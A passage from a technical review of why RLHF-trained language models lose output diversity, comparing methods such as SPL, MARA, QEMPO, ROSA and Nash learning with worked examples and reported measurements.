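and its optimum is proportional to π₀(y|x)^(β/α) exp(r(x, y)/α). This is the usual optimum raised to the power β/α and rescaled, so α = β gives back ordinary RLHF and a larger α flattens the distribution. In the earlier example of three jokes at β = 0.02, the top joke had 97 per cent of the probability. Setting α to 0.04 lowers that to 81 per cent, and setting it to 0.1 lowers it to 54 per cent.

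Raising the sampling temperature affects each token separately, so a long answer has hundreds of chances to include a bad word. SPL instead flattens the distribution over whole answers without changing their ranking by probability. At α = 1, if the reference model favors neither answer, an 80/20 split among raters produces an 80/20 split in the answers. Slocum and colleagues got their best results with values between α = β and α = 1. Quality fell at high values of α, perhaps because a policy that reproduces the raters' split also reproduces their mistakes.

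For their main test they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on a public set of human preferences and sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They plotted each of three measures of quality against each of three measures of diversity. On all nine plots SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature, and on six it also beat DPO with every other sampling rule they tried.

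A second test used mathematics problems, where variety helps when only one of many attempts has to succeed. On grade-school problems that a similar model needed more than 64 attempts to solve, SPL outperformed DPO by 10 per cent when each drew 128 answers, and it outperformed DPO with a raised temperature by 4 per cent. SPL needed 84 answers to match DPO with 128. On easy and medium problems ordinary DPO did best, as expected when the most likely answer is usually right.

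### Dividing the reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues trace collapse to the fact that a common answer receives more updates than a rare one. Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, replaces the reward r(y) with r(y)/π(y), treating the π(y) in the denominator as a constant when computing the gradient. An answer that is half as common then earns twice as much each time it appears, and the two effects cancel. The adjustable number z behind each answer's probability changes at the rate

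dzᵢ/dt = rᵢ − pᵢ Σ rₖ,

which is zero when each answer's probability pᵢ is proportional to its reward. Jokes worth 1.0 and 0.9 settle at 52.6 and 47.4 per cent. The method fits the general scheme above, because its average update is the gradient of Σ r(y) log π(y), a function of the whole policy that is largest at exactly those proportions.

In practice, an answer's frequency is its share of the group that GRPO samples. In an earlier example, the group contained joke A three times, with a reward of 2.01, and joke B once, with a reward of 2.00. GRPO gave each copy of A an advantage of +0.58 and gave B −1.73. Dividing the rewards by the frequencies, 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, changes them to 2.68 and 8.00. The advantages become −0.58 for each copy of A and +1.73 for B, so training now reinforces B instead of suppressing it.

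Sinha and colleagues tested this on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles that each have a known, finite set of valid answers. They measured the share of those answers that a trained model eventually produced. The scaling raised this share from GRPO's 16 per cent to 44 per cent on causal graphs, from 32 to 90 per cent on three-dimensional block structures, and from 10 to 61 per cent on Boolean rules. The causal-graph result is the best of the fifteen combinations of settings they tried. With groups of four answers, the share on causal graphs was under 18 per cent, barely above GRPO, and with groups of 32 it ranged from 26 to 35 per cent.

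Joke-telling lacks two features of the puzzles: a clear test of when two answers are the same, and rewards with a meaningful zero. If four versions of a joke differ by a word each, each counts as a separate answer with a frequency of one quarter. All the rewards are then multiplied by four, and GRPO's normalisation removes the factor, so the method has no effect unless different wordings of the same joke are grouped together. Bradley-Terry scores have no meaningful zero because only the differences between them matter. Scores of 1.0 and 0.5 lead to a split of 67 to 33. Adding 10 to both leaves every predicted comparison unchanged but moves the split to 51 to 49. A developer using a learned reward would therefore have to choose the zero point, which would determine how often the model gave its weaker answers.

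### Levelling the rewards of good answers

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* keeps the KL penalty as it is and changes the scores. Under that penalty, two answers y and z are equally likely at the optimum when

r(x, y) + β log π₀(y|x) = r(x, z) + β log π₀(z|x).

The paper's method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that every answer that counts as good is equally likely under the optimal policy. The anchor z is a good answer that has high probability under the reference model π₀, and MARA raises the rewards of good answers that have low probability under π₀. Setting the probabilities of y and z equal and solving for the new reward of y gives r(x, z) + β log [π₀(z|x)/π₀(y|x)]. Answers that do not count as good keep their original rewards.

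The changes to the reward can be small. If the reference model uses one correct method 99 times as often as another, a bonus of β log 99 for the rarer method makes the optimal policy use the two equally often. At β = 0.01, this bonus is 0.046.

Once the anchor is fixed, MARA's reward depends only on the prompt and the single answer. A per-answer reward can therefore produce a varied policy when combined with a KL penalty. The added reward cancels the reference model's preferences among the good answers, and the entropy term in the penalty spreads the policy over them. The paper's abstract reports higher quality and more diversity for language models and for a model that designs molecules, without any separate measure of diversity. But like entropy, the method treats each wording as a separate answer, so a joke with a thousand acceptable wordings would get a thousand times the total probability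 of a joke with one.

### Maximum entropy above a quality floor

Another approach is to maximize variety subject to a constraint on quality. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, look for the policy with the highest entropy whose average reward is at least that of the RLHF policy. The solution is proportional to exp(λr(x, y)), where λ is just large enough to meet the constraint. This formula doesn't include the reference model's probabilities, so answers with equal reward are equally likely, even if the reference model favored some of them. A variant, QEMPO-KL, also limits the distance from the reference model.

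Pan and colleagues trained four open models on a public preference dataset and compared their answers on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. The first number in each cell below is diversity, averaged over vocabulary, meaning and sentence structure. The second is GPT-4o's quality rating out of 10.

| Starting model | Before training | RLHF | SPL | QEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.3 / 6.00 | 40.4 / 6.30 | 42.7 / 6.29 | 42.9 / 6.54 |
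| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.3 / 5.32 | 41.8 / 5.68 | 43.6 / 5.15 | 43.8 / 5.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 / 7.78 | 37.0 / 7.90 | 40.8 / 7.82 | 38.7 / 7.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 / 7.67 | 38.0 / 7.80 | 37.2 / 6.71 | 39.2 / 7.84 |

QEMPO was more diverse than RLHF on all four models and no worse in quality, though its quality advantage on the two larger models is within the variation between runs. Pan and colleagues attribute SPL's poor result on Llama-3.1-8B to its separate treatment of entropy and cross-entropy. That explanation is doubtful because their own losses have the same form as SPL's. Once terms are collected, QEMPO-KL's loss is SPL's with α = 0.014 and β = 0.01, and QEMPO's is SPL's with α = 0.004 and β = 0. The table is therefore better evidence about how to set the two weights than about which principle is better. Pan and colleagues also chose λ by hand, so training did not enforce the quality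 floor.

The methods differ most clearly on two small problems. In the first, two answers are equally good, but the reference model gives one 99 times as often as the other. In the second, the reference model produces the jokes with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 equally often.

| Method | Equally good answers, 99 to 1 at the start | Share of the joke worth 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.02 | 99 to 1 | 99.3% |
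| SPL, β = 0.02 and α = 0.04 | 10 to 1 | 92.4% |
| QEMPO, with the average reward of the first row | 1 to 1 | 99.3% |
| Inverse probability scaling, no KL penalty | 1 to 1 | 52.6% |
| MARA, if both answers count as good | 1 to 1 | 50% |

QEMPO removes the reference model's bias but remains just as sensitive to small differences in score, which may only be errors in the reward model. SPL reduces both problems but removes neither. MARA removes both, but only among answers that score above a threshold someone has to choose.

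### Matching a target within a group

In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) give each answer in a GRPO group a target share proportional to exp(r/T), where T is a temperature, and penalise the squared difference between that target and the policy's share. They compute the policy's share from the average log-probability per token, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage.

Because of that averaging, one of their propositions holds for the per-token shares but not for the policy itself. It states that a perfect match makes the policy choose answers in proportion to exp(r/T). Take two answers of 100 tokens whose rewards differ by 0.1, with T = 1. A perfect match requires their log-probabilities to differ by 0.1 per token, or 10 for the whole answer. The policy would then give the higher-reward answer about 22,000 times as often as the other, while the proposition implies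 a ratio of about 1.1. The method does make answers of equal length and equal reward equally likely, but it doesn't spread probability over answers whose rewards are only nearly equal.

The method scored 43.9 per cent on a measure of solution quality for a benchmark of hard optimisation problems, such as finding short routes, against 40.1 per cent for GRPO. With the problems presented as images, it scored 43.1 per cent, against 38.4 per cent for GRPO. These results suggest that training explored more widely, although they don't measure how much the solutions varied.

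### Scoring a set of answers

All these methods need some estimate of how common an answer is. A set-level reward avoids the estimate by scoring several answers together, so that repetition is visible within the sample. In set reinforcement learning, as *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) defines it, the policy answers the same prompt n times independently, and a function f(x, y₁, …, yₙ) gives the whole set one score, regardless of the order of the answers. Training maximises the average of f over such sets.

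The simplest case has two answers. Let f be their average reward, plus λ if they differ. Two independent answers differ with probability 1 − Σ π(y|x)², so the average score is

Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) + λ(1 − Σ π(y|x)²),

which is the second diversity objective from earlier in this section, with its optimum at 75 and 25 per cent for the two jokes. Neither the developer nor the training program needs to know π. Comparing two samples is enough.

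Any set-level objective can be rewritten as a reward for single answers by defining g(y) as the average score that the objective's function f gives to sets containing y. Orney and colleagues point out that this is still not ordinary reinforcement learning, because g depends on the other answers the policy tends to produce. They reserve the term "set-level objective" for functions f that no fixed g can replace.

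The score is for the whole set, but training has to adjust the probability of each answer. The direct method gives every answer in the set the same credit, which is the set's score f minus a baseline. This is noisy because a dull answer gets as much credit as the better answers in its set, and estimating the baseline requires sampling many sets. Orney and colleagues instead sample N answers, where N is larger than the set size n, and form many sets of n from them. For example, eight answers give 70 possible sets of four. An answer's credit, which they call its marginal set advantage, is the average score of the sets that contain it minus the average score of all the sets. They prove that this gives the right gradient on average, up to a constant factor, and it can replace the advantage in GRPO without further changes.

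The group with three copies of joke A and one of joke B has six pairs. With λ = 0.1, the three pairs of identical jokes score 2.01 and the three mixed pairs score 2.105, so the average is 2.0575. Joke B appears only in mixed pairs, so its credit is +0.0475. Each copy of joke A appears in two identical pairs and one mixed pair, so its credit is about −0.016.

Scoring a set does not by itself favour variety. One common set-level score is the highest reward among the n answers, as in best-of-N sampling. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, note that with a single reward function this score always has an optimal policy that gives the same answer every time. If the best joke scores 1, telling it n times gives a maximum of 1, and no set can score higher. Variety becomes necessary only if f falls when answers repeat.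 Orney and colleagues multiply the set's average reward by the number of distinct strategies in it and divide by n. A later section reports their results from training a model on this score.

### Worthless answers and misranked policies

GX-Chen and colleagues, whose first author also led the work on MARA, raise two main objections to adding diversity terms. One is that an entropy term keeps even very bad answers possible. This hardly matters for a single bad answer, since at λ = 0.1 a joke worth 0 is about 22,000 times less likely than one worth 1. But a language model can produce far more bad texts than good ones. If there are 100,000 texts worth 0 besides the jokes worth 1.0 and 0.9, the optimal policy at the same λ produces a text worth 0 77 per cent of the time.

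A reference model that makes nonsense very unlikely protects against this, which is a reason not to discard the reference model, as QEMPO does, or weaken its influence, as SPL does. Pan and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained on mathematics questions with automatic checking. Entropy rose too far and the reward dropped sharply. Training became stable once they applied the term that encourages entropy only to correct answers.

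The other objection is that a diversity bonus can rank a worse policy above a better one. One common form multiplies an answer's reward by its average distance from the other sampled answers. A policy that always gives the same perfect answer then scores 0, because the distance is always 0. If answers are sampled in pairs and differing answers are at distance 1, a policy that gives the perfect answer half the time and a worthless one the other half scores 0.25. GX-Chen and colleagues accept that the best policy under such a bonus may still be good. But training passes through many imperfect policies, and the bonus can push it towards worse ones.

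They also argue that a product of reward and diversity for the whole set, the form that Orney and colleagues use, can have an optimum that does not maximise reward. A small calculation supports this. Suppose there are two perfect answers and one worthless one, each a different strategy, and the sets have four members. A policy that splits evenly between the perfect answers has an average score of 0.469. The best policy scores 0.475 and gives the worthless answer about 7 per cent of the time, because including a third strategy raises the diversity factor more than it lowers the average reward. With sets of two or three, the even split is best.

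Orney and colleagues see credit for failed but unusual attempts as an advantage. A new approach often fails at first, and a model that drops it at once will never learn to make it work. They contrast this with an ordinary bonus, r + λd, where d is an answer's novelty, from 0 to 1. If the model is right with probability p, a wrong answer gains probability only when its novelty exceeds the average by more than p/λ. At λ = 0.5, no wrong answer can meet that condition once the model is right more than half the time.

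Which side is right depends on when the variety is wanted. During training on problems that the model cannot yet solve, putting some probability on failures may help the model learn later. In a finished model that tells jokes to the public, the 7 per cent is simply a drawback. GX-Chen and colleagues would get variety from uncertainty about what the user wants, which the next section discusses.

### Answers to different prompts

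As defined, none of these methods rewards diversity across prompts. SPL and QEMPO measure entropy separately for each prompt. Inverse probability scaling counts frequencies among answers to one prompt, and MARA compares each answer with an anchor for the same prompt. Li and colleagues match a target within one group of answers, and Orney and colleagues draw every set from a single prompt. These methods may make an overused name less common among the answers to one story prompt, but they don't measure how often it appears in stories written for other prompts.

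The general scheme can cover this case if F measures something that answers to different prompts have in common. Let m(name) be the share of stories, across all prompts, whose heroine has a given name, and let F be the entropy of m. The effective reward of a story is then r(x, y) − λ log m(name), up to a constant. If λ = 0.1, and 70 per cent of heroines are named Mara and 30 per cent Elin, a story about Elin receives a reward 0.085 higher than an equally good one about Mara, whatever the prompt.

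A policy can also satisfy this objective without varying its answers to the same prompt. If it always uses the name Mara in the lighthouse story and Elin in the heist, it gets the full bonus for two names. The entropy of names over all stories equals the average entropy of names within each prompt plus the mutual information between prompt and name, which measures how strongly the name depends on the prompt. Same-prompt methods directly raise only the average within-prompt entropy.

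A set-level version would draw one answer to each of n different prompts and score them together. Comparing whole texts would be useless, since a story about a lighthouse and a story about a heist differ anyway. The score would have to be based on specific features that should not recur, such as names, plots or turns of phrase, and someone would have to choose them.

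## Formal analysis: when choosing at random is the best policy

Choosing at random is the wrong policy in Christiano's example of a claim that is 80 per cent likely to be true, where he wanted the model to say "Probably" every time. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, also favours this answer. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower is better. Saying "80 per cent" scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 on average. Always saying "yes" scores 0.20, and saying "yes" four times in five and "no" otherwise scores 0.32. Randomising prevents a million users from all getting the same wrong answer, but only by giving a fifth of them the answer that the model considers unlikely.

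The uncertainty here is about a fact that is the same for every user, so the model should state that uncertainty in its answer. A request for a random number is different because there is no fact to be uncertain about. If the organiser of a weekly raffle with 100 tickets asks a model for the winning number and it always replies 97, the same ticket wins every week. The draw is fair only if the model gives each number an equal probability of being chosen, and a single reply can't show whether it does. A writer who asks for a story idea in five separate chats also needs the replies to differ.

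A prompt may also not reveal the user's taste. Someone who asks for a joke may love puns or hate them. Christiano doubted that pursuing a randomly chosen goal was a good way to reflect the range of human goals, and preferred choosing the goal deliberately or optimising an aggregate of several. His doubt is reasonable for questions of opinion. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55 per cent choose a higher minimum wage, 20 per cent education and training, 15 per cent a universal basic income and 10 per cent lower taxes on the wealthy. They suggest that a model should reflect this range, which it could do with one fixed reply that sets out all four views and how much support each has. A summary of the options would not serve a user who wants one joke.

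### Uncertainty about what the user wants

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that variety is the rational response to uncertainty about the reward. Their method, ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions), replaces the single reward function with a probability distribution over reward functions, each of which can represent a different user. The policy independently generates a set of n answers to a prompt. In the main version, each reward function gives the set the score of the answer it rates highest, and the objective is the average of these scores over the distribution.

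Suppose 60 per cent of users want answer A, 40 per cent want answer B, and a user is satisfied if the wanted answer appears among the n. If the policy gives A with probability p, the share of satisfied users is

0.6[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] + 0.4[1 − pⁿ].

With n = 1 this is 0.4 + 0.2p, so the best policy always gives A. With n = 2 it becomes 0.4 + 1.2p − p², which is highest at p = 0.6. That policy satisfies 76 per cent of users, against 60 per cent for a policy that always gives A. For any larger n, the best policy satisfies

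p/(1 − p) = (0.6/0.4)^(1/(n−1)),

which puts A at about 55 per cent for n = 3 and close to 50 per cent for large n. A second copy of A adds nothing for users who already have one, so extra draws are worth more when they give B a chance.

With more than two answers, the best policy does not always match the users' shares, even when n = 2. The table applies GX-Chen and colleagues' general formula to the imaginary survey and assumes that each respondent wants only the option they chose.

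| Option | Share of users | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | 55% | 100% | 73% | 47% | 35% |
| Education and training | 20% | 0% | 26% | 26% | 25% |
| Basic income | 15% | 0% | 1% | 19% | 22% |
| Lower taxes | 10% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 17% |

At n = 2 the smallest group never gets its answer, while at n = 8 it gets that answer more often than in proportion to its size. To make the answers match the survey, a developer would have to adjust the weights of the reward functions for each value of n.

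Uncertainty about taste is a reason to vary the answers only when each user can ask again or pick from a list. If a million people each ask for one joke, always giving A satisfies 600,000 of them, while giving A 60 per cent of the time satisfies 520,000 on average.

Even then, randomising is best only if the model produces each answer independently of the others. If the second answer could depend on the first, the model would give A and then B, which satisfies everyone. GX-Chen and colleagues discuss a method that writes the whole set in one reply, so that later answers can depend on earlier ones. They object that it requires a strict format and long replies, and that its current form does not assign separate credit to each answer. They also note that researchers disagree about whether writing answers in sequence helps current models.

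### Why one reward function is not enough

As the previous section explained, best-of-n sampling never requires variety when there is a single known reward. Averaging the users' rewards before taking the maximum produces a single reward again. Answer A is then worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.4, so the set AB scores 0.6, the same as AA. Taking the maximum for each user and then averaging gives AB a score of 1 and AA a score of 0.6. AB's advantage also depends on using the maximum, because if each user scored a set by its average answer, AB would score 0.5 and AA 0.6.

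Training follows the same logic: for each reward function, an answer's credit is the best score in the group minus the best score without that answer. In a group with three copies of A and one B, each A gets no credit because removing it leaves two others. Removing B leaves 40 per cent of users with nothing, so B gets 0.4. But in a group with two copies of each, no answer gets any credit, so the group provides no training signal. Larger groups contain more duplicates, so GX-Chen and colleagues suggest using at least two answers but fewer than twice the number of reward functions. They also propose a smoother alternative to the maximum that still gives duplicates some credit.

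ROSA can also spread a policy over several correct answers to one question. If each correct answer has its own reward function and all the functions have equal weight, the only optimal policy gives every correct answer equally often, for any n of at least 2. Here the separate functions serve more to specify which differences the developer cares about than to represent uncertainty. A checker that accepts any correct answer supplies only one reward function, so someone has to divide it into separate functions for different answers. GX-Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ROSA, like a diversity bonus, needs more information than the original reward provides.

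### Tests of ROSA

In the clearest test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small network to continue a list of integers under two opposing rewards. One reward gave +1 if every new integer had the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, −1 if every one had the opposite parity, and 0 for a mixture. The other reward reversed the signs. The two rewards cancel for every output, so ordinary training gave the network nothing to learn from, and multiplying the reward by a diversity score did not help. Under ROSA, the network learned to produce both kinds of list, and about half of its single attempts satisfied a given reward.

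They then trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, on mathematics problems with four rewards. Each reward required a correct answer in a different length range: up to 400 characters, 400 to 1,600, 1,600 to 4,000, or 4,000 to 40,000. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. ROSA produced answers in all four ranges and solved as many problems overall as ordinary training did.

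The example answers suggest that the extra variety could be shallow. Asked to evaluate (1 + 2i)6 − 3i, the ROSA model produced one answer of 196 characters and another of 4,245. Both used the same two steps, but the longer one then explained the importance of imaginary numbers several times in nearly the same words. The model was rewarded for length, which it could add by repeating itself.

Another experiment made the judging uncertain. Each mathematics problem had eight judges, each of which accepted one particular answer. Only six, three or one of the eight accepted the right answer, and the learner did not know which judges those were. ROSA coped better with the wrong judges than ordinary training did, and also better than two cautious methods of combining the judges. The comparison with ordinary training is more informative, because the cautious methods were weak baselines here. One used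 the lowest of the eight rewards, which is zero for every answer whenever the judges disagree. The other subtracted the standard deviation of the rewards from their mean. When three of eight judges are right, this gives the correct answer 0.375 − 0.484 = −0.11, which is worse than the 0 for an answer that no judge accepts. Models trained with ROSA on these noisy judges also did better on AIME 2025, a set of harder competition problems, when they had several attempts.

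In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the reward functions and chose their weights. A chatbot developer would have to estimate both from people, for instance by treating disagreement among raters as data about different tastes. The experiments do not test whether those estimates would be good enough.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Randomising can also be the best policy when a group's preferences have no consistent order. Suppose a third of users rank three jokes 1, 2, 3, another third rank them 2, 3, 1, and the rest rank them 3, 1, 2. Two-thirds then prefer joke 1 to joke 2, two-thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 3 to 1. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) stresses that such a cycle can arise even when every rater is consistent. No set of scores can represent it, because joke 1 would have to score higher than joke 2, 2 higher than 3, and 3 higher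 than 1.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Training becomes a game between two policies, in which each is trained to produce answers that people prefer to the other's. The solution is a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time. When both players use it, they are in a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

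In the joke cycle, let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the policy's probabilities for the three jokes. A rival that always tells joke 1 beats joke 2 and loses to joke 3 by equal margins, so it wins more than half the time whenever p₂ is greater than p₃. By the same reasoning, always telling joke 2 beats the policy when p₃ is greater than p₁, and always telling joke 3 does when p₁ is greater than p₂. The policy loses to none of the three rivals only if it tells each joke a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors.

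Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, knew this solution long before language models existed and call it a maximal lottery. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove that Nash learning computes one. They tested the result on Gemma 2 2B, using 2,048 comparisons generated from imaginary people with cyclic preferences among red, green and blue. A model trained to approximate the maximal lottery named each colour about a third of the time. The RLHF model always named green, although the preferences gave no reason to favour it over the other two.

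Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium is also more stable. They describe three groups of users whose combined preferences form a cycle. If the groups are nearly equal in size, a very small change in their sizes changes which answer has the highest reward, and a policy that maximises reward switches completely to that answer. The equilibrium barely changes, giving the three answers 33.8, 33.8 and 32.3 per cent of the time when one group is a percentage point below a third and the others are half a point above.

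This contrast depends on ignoring the KL penalty. If the reward model learns from equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the same small imbalance produces scores of about 0.01, 0 and −0.01. At β = 0.1, with a reference model that gives the three answers equal probability, ordinary RLHF would choose them about 37, 33 and 30 per cent of the time, respectively. At β = 0.01, the shares would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

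### When one answer beats all the others

Nash learning does not favour variety in general. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if no pair of answers ties, the solution is a single answer exactly when that answer wins a majority against each of the others, however narrowly. In one of the paper's examples, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with 53, 52 and 51 per cent of the vote, so the solution is to give the fourth answer every time. A joke that narrowly wins every comparison would therefore receive all the probability under Nash learning too.

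It also follows that two answers share the probability only if they tie. In the earlier example, where 60 per cent of users want A and 40 per cent want B, Nash learning always gives A, while ROSA mixes the two at any n above 1. Nash learning is designed to find an answer that the majority would not trade for another, and ROSA is designed to include something for each user. By itself, Nash learning does no more than ordinary RLHF to prevent the KL-penalised objective from amplifying a majority view, and without a penalty of its own it removes the minority's answer completely.

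Maura-Rivero and colleagues show this with two people who rank the colours red, green, blue and three who rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each other colour by three votes to two, and the maximal-lottery model named blue almost every time. The RLHF model named red almost every time, because red wins seven comparisons in total and blue wins six. When the researchers removed green, the RLHF model switched to blue. The experiment is a good argument for the lottery as a voting rule, but both models gave answers with almost no variety.

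How often Nash learning produces a mixture therefore depends on how often no single answer beats all the others. Liu and colleagues prove that the absence of such a winner becomes almost certain as the number of possible answers grows. With three raters, the chance of a winner is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers. They assume that each rater builds a ranking by drawing answers one at a time, with chances proportional to fixed weights, and that no weight exceeds another by more than a fixed factor.

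But this assumption does not describe a population with cyclic tastes. Under it, a rater puts answer i above answer j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λ is an answer's weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward of log λ, so a large enough panel would rank any fixed list of answers with different weights in a consistent order. The cycles appear because the theorem fixes the number of raters while adding more answers of similar quality, until the panel misorders some of them by chance. A policy that mixed answers because of these cycles would be responding to sampling error. The theorem does not establish whether real users have cyclic preferences about jokes or stories, which is an empirical question.

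ROSA and Nash learning also both find the best policy for each prompt separately. Varying the heroine's name in the lighthouse story therefore does not discourage the policy from reusing the same names in the heist story.

### What "in the limit" would require

Christiano expected ordinary RLHF to reach a reasonable randomised policy in the limit, perhaps with orders of magnitude more labels. More labels would help with random numbers by removing false favourites. But when people want a mixture because a popular answer has become stale, more labels alone can't produce it.

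For that, the developer would have to collect new comparisons as the policy changed. Raters would mark down a joke that the model told too often, the developer would refit the reward model to the new labels, and training would reduce the joke's probability. The process would then repeat. The raters would need to know how often the model told each joke, and the developer would have to discard old labels or give them less weight, because they reflect reactions to an earlier policy.

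Training needs many more labels as the policy gets close to the best mixture. If raters' dislike of repetition follows the entropy term with λ = 0.1, the best mixture of the two jokes worth 1.0 and 0.9 tells the first joke 73.1 per cent of the time. At an even split, the first joke's effective reward is 0.1 higher, and detecting that gap at two standard errors takes about 1,600 comparisons. If training overshoots to 75 per cent, the second joke's effective reward is only 0.01 higher, and detecting that takes about 160,000. These counts are for one pair of jokes and one prompt, and the labels begin to go out of date as soon as the policy changes. Christiano did not give this calculation, but it fits his estimate of the labelling required.

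Cyclic preferences could produce a similar process even if raters knew nothing about frequency. Munos and colleagues note that a reward model scores each answer relative to the alternatives in its training data, so the scores depend on the policy that produced those alternatives. Suppose the policy in the joke cycle tells joke 1 with 80 per cent probability and jokes 2 and 3 with 10 per cent each. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to pairs drawn from this policy gives jokes 1, 2 and 3 scores of about 0, −0.48 and +0.48. Joke 3 scores highest because it beats joke 1, which appears in most of the comparisons.

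If the developer then trained hard on those scores, the policy would move to joke 3. The next round of labels would favour joke 2, which beats joke 3, and the round after that would favour joke 1 again. The policy could keep cycling through the jokes without ever telling all three equally often. Munos and colleagues note that conventional methods for solving such games usually converge only as a mixture of past policies, so the developer would have to store the old models and choose among them at random.

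Their own algorithm, Nash-MD, avoids this by training the policy against a blend of the current policy and the initial one. They prove that the latest policy itself converges to the equilibrium of a game that includes a KL penalty. The proof covers policies that store a separate probability for every answer, which language models do not do. The method needs no new labels as the policy changes, as long as the preference model remains accurate for the answers it compares.

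## Measurements of trained models: how much variety is lost, and when

The algebra describes the optimum of one stage of training, but a finished model has been through several. Counting is enough to reveal repetition in jokes. In 2023 Jentzsch and Kersting collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT, and 25 jokes made up over 90 per cent of them. Stories and summaries seldom repeat word for word, so they need a different measure. A count from one finished model also can't show which stage of training caused the repetition, so researchers need to compare copies of a model saved before and after each stage.

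### Ways of measuring variety

One group of measures counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Researchers divide the number of distinct n-grams in a set of answers by the number they would expect from words drawn at random, so that short answers gain no advantage. Like entropy, this measure counts different wordings of one joke as variety. It can also understate variety, because an answer that keeps repeating one sentence lowers the score of the whole set, even if no other answer resembles it.

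Sentence embeddings are meant to capture meaning. A neural network converts each answer into a list of numbers, and researchers compute the cosine similarity of each pair of lists, which is 1 for identical answers and near 0 for unrelated ones. The embedding distance is 1 minus this similarity, averaged over the pairs. It is close to 0 for paraphrases, but it also depends on topic, format and tone. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and the median similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72 with one OpenAI embedding model.

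The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. Researchers put the similarities between all pairs of n answers in a table, divide every entry by n, and take the exponential of the entropy of the table's eigenvalues. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2:

- two copies of one joke (s = 1) have eigenvalues 1 and 0, and score 1;
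- two unrelated jokes (s = 0) have eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.5, and score 2.

The scale is easy to misread. Two answers with a similarity of 0.7 score about 1.5. Sixteen answers with that similarity between every pair score only 3.9, even if a reader would find sixteen different ideas among them.

Some researchers also measure diversity with a classifier that judges whether one answer implies or contradicts another, a task called natural language inference (NLI). Many contradictions count as high logical diversity, but they could come from a range of views or from incoherence.

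The most direct way to measure variety is to count distinct answers. NoveltyBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, uses a classifier to decide whether two answers are distinct. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, this classifier scored 0.81 against human judgements, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A count ignores how much distinct answers differ, and it depends on how different two answers, such as two jokes, must be to count as distinct.

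No automatic measure of variety matches human judgement closely. Tevet and Berant tested several against human raters in 2021. Kirk and colleagues cite the study as validation for measures based on n-grams, embeddings and natural language inference (NLI). Schaeffer and colleagues instead stress that embeddings, the best automatic measure of varied content, still did worse than human raters, and that every neural measure did worse once differences in wording could no longer help it.

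### RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) made the early comparison most directly relevant to RLHF. They trained LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts. They trained the first version by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate about 120,000 example summaries. They then trained a second version from the first by RLHF, using a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons and a KL penalty of β = 0.05. For the same-prompt test, each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts.

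The RLHF version's summaries of the same post were much less varied, as measured by n-grams and embedding distance. The NLI measure showed no meaningful difference. Kirk and colleagues found the same pattern in several sizes of OPT, another family of models.

Kirk and colleagues also measured cross-prompt diversity, which is the variety within a set of 500 summaries, each of a different post. RLHF lowered this too, but by much less. The test is not very sensitive, because summaries of posts on different subjects will vary a lot anyway. Even so, the drop suggests that the RLHF model was converging on a common style. To check whether the reward model's scoring was enough to explain the drop, they drew 16 summaries of each post from the supervised model and kept the one with the highest reward. These were at least about as varied across posts as ordinary supervised summaries. The loss therefore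 depended on how training used the reward, as well as on which summaries scored highly.

Kirk and colleagues found that raising β reduced both same-prompt diversity and quality. The drop in diversity is hard to reconcile with the formula for the optimum. As β grows, the optimal policy approaches the reference model, which here was more varied than the trained policy. Perhaps the trained policies were far from their optimum, in which case the formula does not reliably predict the effect of a given β in practice.

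They also compared supervised and RLHF models that follow general instructions, and their initial tests found no meaningful difference in diversity. They suspected that their measures had missed a difference, because the measures suit short texts better than long ones. The supervised model may also have lacked variety from the start, because it had learned from answers written by text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

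### Thirteen checkpoints of one model family

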